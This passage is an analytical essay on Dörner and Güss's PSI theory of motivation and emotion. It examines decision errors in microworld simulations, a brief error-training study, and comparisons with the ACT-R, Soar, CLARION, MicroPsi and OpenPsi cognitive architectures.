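In their 2022 paper, Dörner and Güss apply the theory directly. They describe 24 errors in three microworlds: WinFire; Choco Fine, a chocolate company with more than 1,000 variables; and Moro, in which the player advises a tribe of about 500 semi-nomads at the edge of the Sahara. Besides the 535 students, they observed 75 German and Austrian managers on training courses and 114 German and US students who played Moro. They compare their approach to an ethnographer's. They watched and took notes, and they give one case for each error without counting how often each occurred.

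Dörner and Güss argue that people commit these errors to protect their feeling of competence, not simply because the problems are too hard. When competence falls, people feel uneasy and do whatever brings quick relief. They list seven such action tendencies: safeguarding (constant checking), flight, affirmative thinking (noticing only what fits one's view), cognitive defence (rejecting what does not fit), actionism (acting to prove that one can), exploration and affiliative action (securing the group's approval).

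**Safeguarding.** Some groups with three hours to manage Moro for 24 simulated months spent the first 90 minutes collecting information before making any decisions. Nobody can know everything about such a system, and much of what matters becomes visible only once the system starts to change. Dörner and Güss suggest that the players felt safe taking notes and doing sums because they knew how to do these things. They could not fail while they were preparing, and if they failed later, they could blame missing information.

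**Cognitive defence.** A team in Choco Fine decided to advertise its chocolate as modern. It then paid for market research, which showed that customers did not much care whether chocolate was modern. The team still left the campaign unchanged. It may have been tired of the subject, or afraid that a new discussion would upset the group and leave everyone less sure of what to do.

**Actionism.** One team in the Moro simulation skipped discussing goals, drilled deep wells and had the tsetse flies sprayed, because the instructions mentioned too little water and too many flies. The herd grew, ate all the grass and permanently ruined the pasture. Dörner and Güss argue that acting quickly had freed the players from a feeling of weakness.

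These accounts are plausible, but other explanations fit equally well. Another Moro team stopped spraying because the number of flies had hardly changed, with about 30,000 hives one year and 30,500 the next. The team had not realized that spraying was keeping the number down, and the number then rose. A third team reasoned that 1,000 cattle growing by 25% a year would yield 250 new animals, more than enough to replace the 150 slaughtered. It forgot about disease, the age of the herd and the growing number of Moros, and later had to buy cattle to get back to about 2,800. Dörner and Güss say that simple answers like these protect a feeling of certainty or competence. That may be so, but people who feel perfectly secure can also overlook a factor such as the age of a herd.

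The scheme is loose in places. The paper's summary table lists competence as a cause of 16 errors, certainty of seven and affiliation of two, with some overlap. The only cause it gives for the last two errors is time pressure, which is not a need. The text classes avoiding decisions as safeguarding, but the table lists it under exploration. The paper also gives a fire-fighter who waits because nothing is burning yet as an example of exploration, although it defines exploration as admitting ignorance and gathering information.

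### Explanations after the event

A more serious objection is that the thesis can explain opposite behaviour. It can explain both why one team plans for too long and why another hardly plans at all by saying that each is protecting its competence. The same objection applies to the theory's account of anger.

In 2017, Güss and colleagues printed the spoken thoughts of a US participant in a fire-fighting simulation who could not work out how helicopters pick up water. When putting them on patrol, the player said, "Not really sure what that does." Fires then broke out, and the player soon said "I'm in trouble here" and "water thing is making me mad". Güss and colleagues interpret the puzzlement as a need for certainty and the anger as a need for competence, with arousal rising and thinking becoming coarser. That is plausible, but nobody measured the player's arousal. The same article also interprets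 the passage through Maslow's needs for safety and esteem, and through the need for achievement in David McClelland's theory of motivation. All three interpretations fit the passage, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the others.

Hindsight is an even greater problem in historical cases. In 2011, Dörner and Güss published an analysis of Hitler's decisions as commander-in-chief, including those that led to the catastrophe at Stalingrad. They argued that he overestimated his own capabilities, held his opponent's in contempt, stuck rigidly to his methods, blamed scapegoats and lacked self-reflection. In their 2022 paper, they warn that anyone who starts from a disaster and looks back for errors will find them, and they give this as a reason for using microworlds. The warning also applies to their study of Hitler. Microworlds let researchers watch people make decisions, but researchers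 still have to infer the motives.

Dörner and Güss do not claim to have tested their explanation. They ask for studies that turn the theory into specific hypotheses and measure competence, certainty and affiliation, if possible together with heart rate and other bodily signs of arousal. The 2017 article derives three predictions from PSI theory:

- People with a strong need for certainty will also have a strong need for competence.
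- When both needs are high, people may monitor their surroundings more.
- When both needs increase, arousal rises and the resolution level falls, so that people think in one dimension and neglect side effects and long-term effects.

The last is the most useful, because an experimenter could cause the failures. The experimenter could make half the players fail early in a game, check that they feel less competent, and then count how many side effects they consider. Detje did something similar when he tried to annoy players of the Island game, but the groups were too small for a conclusive result.

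The think-aloud recordings could also be used to test the theory. A remark such as "I am not good at this" is a rough sign of low competence, so one could check whether the plans that follow it are shorter. In all four countries, negative remarks about oneself in the cold store simulation belonged to the same cluster of statements as information gathering. This bears on the theory because Dörner and Güss say that people who feel incompetent are unlikely to explore. Either these players were exploring anyway, or they were only checking the thermometer, which would be safeguarding.

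### Ten minutes of training

The list of errors is useful, whatever explains them, if people can learn to avoid them. In *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training* (2024), Hermida and Güss put 16 of the 24 errors on a two-page handout. The participants were undergraduates at the University of North Florida. An experimenter spent about ten minutes going through the handout with half of them before they played, and the others saw it only afterwards.

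| | Trained | Untrained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choco Fine (76 students): mean final capital | $1,270,133 | $962,159 | p = .08, d = .40 |
| WinFire (99 students): median area saved | 97.40% | 84.09% | p < .001, r = .45 |

In 2022, before the study was published, Dörner and Güss wrote that the trained group had performed better in both simulations. Its average was better in both, but the published figures firmly support a training effect only in the fire game. In the chocolate company simulation, the plausible range for the effect runs from a loss of about $42,000 to a gain of about $657,000. Hermida and Güss call this result marginally significant and note that it passes a one-sided test.

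It is less clear what the training changed. Trained students reported fewer errors in the chocolate company (4.95 on average against 6.15) but not reliably fewer in the fire game, where they had performed better. The computer logs show clear differences in the fire game but none in the company. Trained players changed their commands more often during the first minute of the fire game, and in both games such flexibility was associated with better results.

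Hermida and Güss scored how far each player's number of early commands was from the average, so that a high score would indicate an error, either too little action or too much. Trained players in the fire game scored 163 and untrained players 33. By the study's own definition the trained group did worse, yet Hermida and Güss describe the result as less avoidance. Many trained players probably gave an unusually large number of commands early on, which is a good idea in a fire. The handout may have helped largely by getting people to act sooner. This would also explain why it helped less in the chocolate company game, where players have less need to act quickly.

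The study did not measure needs, so it cannot show that the training worked by making people less protective of their competence. If anything, the success of a plain list better fits the view that people make these errors because they do not know about them. Dörner and Güss consider such lists risky because almost every item is sometimes good advice. They would rather teach people to stop and ask, "Why am I doing this?" A third group trained only to ask that question would have tested their theory more directly.

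## PSI beside ACT-R, Soar and other architectures

Dörner and Güss write in the abstract of their 2013 article that PSI theory, "in contrast to other existing theories", models motivation and emotion as well as cognition. ACT-R and Soar are the obvious theories to check this claim against. John Laird, who has worked on Soar for forty years, calls them the two oldest and most widely used cognitive architectures in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022).

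### How ACT-R and Soar choose the next step

ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought–Rational) grew out of a 1973 model of human memory. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019), in *ACT-R*, describe it as a set of modules for seeing, remembering, moving the hands and keeping track of goals. The modules have buffers, small stores whose contents the rest of the program can read. About every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, the program compares its if–then rules with the buffers. If several rules fit, it adds random noise to each rule's "utility", a number learned from past rewards, and fires the rule with the highest total. The goal is just another item in a buffer, and either the researcher who builds the model or one of the rules puts it there. Researchers fit these models to detailed laboratory data on memory, learning and problem solving, and also compare them with brain scans. According to *From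 Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), an ACT-R model predicts the relative timing and size of a brain region's responses in different conditions without free parameters, although researchers estimate the shape of the response for each region separately.

Soar works with operators, which are actions such as moving a block or recalling a fact. Some rules propose operators, others express preferences among them ("A is better than B"), and others carry out the chosen one. All rules that fit the situation fire at once, and a fixed procedure then picks a single operator. If the preferences don't settle the choice, the program reaches an "impasse" and opens a substate, a separate workspace where it uses the same machinery to work out what to do. Soar has no predefined structure for goals. They come from the knowledge that a programmer or instructor gives the agent, and impasses add subgoals.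 Soar can learn from reward, but it has no built-in reward, so someone has to write the rules that define what counts as one. Most work with Soar aims more at building capable agents than at matching human data. Laird lists simulated military pilots with more than 8,000 rules and Rosie, an agent that learned over 60 games and puzzles from instructions in ordinary language. One exception is a Soar model that solves word puzzles, such as finding the word that goes with "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" ("cheese"). Its results account for 98% of the variation in how hard people find the puzzles.

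### Thirsty and lost

Suppose an agent needs water but doesn't know where to find any. A PSI agent becomes less certain as well as thirsty, so it may go exploring. Its rising arousal also makes it plan fewer steps ahead, and it may mistake a dry hollow for a pond.

A Soar agent gets thirsty only if its programmer gives it a sensor for water and a rule that turns a low reading into a goal. Suppose such an agent selects the operator "find water" but has no rule for carrying it out from an unknown place. It then reaches an impasse. In the substate, it can search its semantic memory, which holds facts, for a map of the ponds, and its episodic memory, which holds past experiences, for the last time it drank. If it finds a pond in memory, it can imagine walking in each direction and compare the results. If no direction looks better than the others, the agent reaches a second impasse inside the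 first, and a rule may make it choose at random when time is short. When the agent reasons its way to an answer, Soar compiles the reasoning into a new rule, a process called chunking, so the agent won't face that impasse again. Chunking leaves out random choices because they could turn out differently next time.

So far the two agents do much the same thing: they consult memory, then plan, then try something. But failure affects them differently. A Soar agent matches its rules as exactly after ten failures as after one. An impasse means the agent lacks the knowledge to make one decision, and it ends as soon as the agent can decide. In a Psi agent, low certainty carries over to whatever the agent does next, including looking for food.

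A programmer could easily add PSI's needs to Soar, since a few rules could keep track of water levels and failures. Arousal and resolution would be harder to add. As Laird explains in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), an agent's rules in both architectures cannot read or directly change the numbers that the architecture uses to rank memories and rules. To make a frightened agent remember less precisely, a programmer would have to change the architecture itself.

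### Emotion in other architectures before 2013

Several researchers had made changes of this kind before the article appeared. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, added emotion to Soar using appraisal theory, which holds that emotions result from how someone judges a situation, such as whether it was sudden, whether it helps them reach their goal and who caused it. Marinier and colleagues argue that an agent has to make these judgements anyway to decide what to attend to and what to do, so emotion is a by-product of how it normally works. They implemented 11 of the 16 judgements in Klaus Scherer's version of the theory.

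The strength of an emotion depends heavily on surprise:

strength = [(1 − *P*)(1 − *D*) + *P* × *D*] × average of the other numerical judgements

Here *P* is how sure the agent was of its prediction and *D* is how far the outcome departed from it. An agent might press a button, certain that a light will go off (*P* = 1). If the light goes off, *D* and the bracket are both 0, and the emotion vanishes as soon as the agent has checked the result. If the light stays on, *D* is 1 and the displeasure persists at full strength. For an agent that thought the chances were even (*P* = 0.5), the bracket is 0.5 whatever happens.

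The agent also has a mood, which moves 10% of the way towards the current emotion in each cycle and fades by 1%. Marinier and colleagues call the combination of mood and emotion a feeling. They ran the agent 1,000 times in each of five mazes. When it was stuck and its feeling was negative, it could give up, and the more negative the feeling, the more likely it was to do so. It gave up slightly sooner in an impossible maze than in the hardest maze it could solve, because it detected that it was making no progress.

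The Soar model does integrate emotion with problem solving, but only narrowly. Feelings directly affect only the decision to give up, and Marinier and colleagues concede that an agent could make this decision without emotions. They had no human data to compare the model with. The agent also has no needs, and its only goal is the target in the maze that the experimenters give it. Its judgements of how far an outcome departs from expectation and how much control it has do resemble certainty and competence in PSI theory. The Soar model gives more detail than PSI theory on what triggers an emotion, but less on how the emotion then affects thinking.

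Belavkin's *On Emotion, Learning and Uncertainty* (2002) used ACT-R to model a classic 1908 experiment by Yerkes and Dodson. Mice had to learn to leave a chamber through the door with a white card, and got an electric shock if they tried the door with a black one. Mice that received medium shocks learned faster than those that received weak or strong ones, especially in poor light. Belavkin matched the data mainly by changing the amount of random noise and the value of the goal, which both affect which rules the model chooses. The analysis also suggested that noise can help, because an agent that behaves more randomly at the start learns more quickly what works. Emotion may therefore make learning more adaptive.

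Belavkin's thesis is partial evidence against the 2013 claim, because it shows that ACT-R could reproduce effects of arousal on learning eleven years before the article. It also partly supports the claim, because Belavkin concluded that ACT-R's own way of choosing rules did not explain why noise and goal value should change during a task, and proposed a new method in which they do change. Belavkin also called PSI "remarkable" as one of the few attempts to compare a model's emotions, and their effect on behaviour, with data.

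CLARION, an architecture from Ron Sun's research group, is the clearest counterexample. One of its four subsystems contains drives for food, water and reproduction, as well as social drives such as affiliation, achievement and fairness. CLARION considers both the strength of a drive and the opportunity to satisfy it, which is close to PSI theory's product of need and expected success. Another subsystem sets goals and adjusts the parameters of the rest. In 2009, Wilson, Sun and Mathews used CLARION to simulate why people do worse under pressure. In their account, anxiety upsets the balance between knowledge people can put into words and skills they cannot.

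### What is left of the claim

Taken literally, the claim in the abstract is wrong, because CLARION is a counterexample. Computational models of emotion were not rare either. In *Computational Modeling of Emotion*, Reisenzein, Hudlicka and colleagues (2013) called them "numerous" and complained that researchers kept starting afresh instead of building on one another's work.

The claim is easier to defend if "theories" means psychological theories of emotion. Reisenzein and colleagues point out that most of these are too imprecise and incomplete to program directly. Dörner's theory was unusual in that respect, though its published descriptions leave a lot open. It is also older than the English article suggests. Dörner's group was publishing on it in the 1990s, well before Marinier and colleagues added emotion to Soar, and the claim would have been easier to defend then.

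PSI theory is still distinctive in starting from needs. Without emotion, Marinier and colleagues' Soar agent would be ordinary Soar, which works well, whereas a PSI agent without needs would have no motives and so no reason to do anything. In the 2005 sketch of his software, Bach similarly writes that the classical architectures tend to study cognitive processes in isolation, while PSI theory is about how motivation and emotion modulate them.

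The standard versions of ACT-R and Soar still had this gap years after the article. Ritter and colleagues note that their diagram of ACT-R contains no emotions, and they expect future versions to add them. Laird lists four kinds of information that both architectures may be missing. Two are close to what PSI theory had from the beginning: built-in appraisals, often related to an agent's needs and goals, and influences on the whole system, such as fatigue, arousal and stress. Laird adds that researchers have studied fatigue and other bodily influences in extensions of ACT-R. Laird rates Soar's use of emotion as "partial" and leaves open whether artificial agents need emotions or only need to fake them when dealing with people.

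PSI differs from CLARION mostly in emphasis. CLARION also has drives in its core design, but its central idea is the distinction between implicit and explicit knowledge. PSI theory centers on how a few settings, driven by needs, change perception, memory and planning all at once.

*Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops* (2025) makes a similar proposal for Soar, linking surprise, nervousness and relief to the stages of meeting and resolving an impasse. Soar would then need no module to create emotions, only one that recognizes these patterns in its own operations. Dörner also did without an emotion module. The proposal depends partly on Soar processing more in parallel when time is short, which it cannot yet do. Recognizing that it is nervous would give a Soar agent information about itself, whereas a Psi agent thinks differently when it is aroused,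 whether or not it can recognize its own state.

### What the rivals have more of

ACT-R and Soar have far more users and much better documentation. Ritter and colleagues count over 1,100 publications on ACT-R. Newcomers can download the program, read a manual its developers keep up to date, work through an eight-unit tutorial and attend a summer school. Soar is free and open source, and researchers have used it to control more than 20 robots. PSI theory has nothing comparable. In its description of Bach's *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*, a book-length account of the theory in English, the publisher lists a "lack of documentation" among the reasons for the theory's limited impact.

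Documentation and precise data matter because they let outsiders find where a theory fails. Soar normally uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it. Laird reports that when researchers tried to model closely how people learn procedures, they had to change Soar so that it learned a rule several times before using it, as ACT-R already did. The data were exact enough to show that part of the design was wrong for humans. Comparisons of average scores in the Island game are too coarse to show which part of Psi is wrong. If Psi agents collect fewer nuggets than people do, the cause could be their planning, memory, needs or the chosen parameter values.

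Still, a good fit to laboratory data is weak evidence about motivation if the experimenter gives every participant the same goal and the task ends before anyone gets hungry or fed up. Belavkin noted that emotions can greatly affect how people do on the tasks that cognitive models simulate, such as puzzles and air traffic control, yet few of the models dealt with emotion. ACT-R's record shows that it is a good theory of remembering and learning, but not that a theory of what people do over two hours or a day can leave out needs.

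### MicroPsi and OpenPsi

Joscha Bach has done the most to make PSI theory usable by other people. His MicroPsi is meant to supply the formal models that Dörner's account lacked. As Bach described it in 2005, it came with graphical editors for agents and their worlds, a 3D viewer, tools for experiments in which agents evolve, and connections to robots. The agents use a single kind of spreading-activation network for knowledge, learning and control.

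Frank Ritter, who co-wrote the ACT-R review, edited the series that includes Bach's *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. In his foreword, he praises the theory's breadth and writes that drives change how an architecture works "on a fundamental level". For example, an agent with drives switches tasks for its own reasons and remembers different things in different situations. But Ritter also warns that the models are "not presented as validated cognitive models, but as theoretical explorations". This description is fair, and it explains how the book can cover so much. MicroPsi made the theory more explicit but did not add evidence that people work this way.

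In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) formalized part of PSI theory, borrowed some technical ideas from MicroPsi and used the result to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft. In three scenarios, they found that the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances "quite well". They also saw the emotions go through phases that another theory describes, in which an emotion is triggered, amplifies itself and then stabilizes. These results are evidence of plausible behaviour, which is the weakest of the three tests that Dörner, Schaub and Detje set for their own agent. OpenPsi is valuable to PSI theory mainly because it shows that a different team could build a working program from part of the theory.

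### Human intelligence and AI

Güss and Dörner extended their argument to artificial intelligence in *The importance of motivation and emotion for explaining human cognition* (2017), a short commentary on an article by Brenden Lake and colleagues about the building blocks of human intelligence. They argue that a theory of human intelligence has to include motivation and emotion. They call the interaction of the two with cognition "the real strength of human intelligence" and say it distinguishes human intelligence from AI.

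The point about human intelligence is easier to accept, since people's motives and moods change while they work on a problem. The contrast with AI was reasonable for most systems in 2017, which pursued a single objective set by their designers, but it is hard to reconcile with Dörner's own work. A Psi agent is also AI, and motivation, emotion and cognition interact in it by design. Güss and Dörner could reply that the agent's states are not real emotions, but Dörner, Schaub and Detje had insisted that their agent really does feel helpless. If they are right, the distinction is between systems with needs, which include people and some machines, and systems without them.

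The commentary also predates the wide use of large language models, which learn from human writing and can therefore produce emotional sentences even if no one has given them needs. Such sentences would be little evidence of emotion, as with the ready-made ones that Dörner's group wrote for their agent. PSI theory suggests a better test, in which researchers look for an internal state that grows when the system fails, lasts into the next task, and makes its plans shorter and its comparisons coarser. They could then hold that state constant, as Dörner and Starker did with arousal and resolution, and see whether the system copes better or worse.
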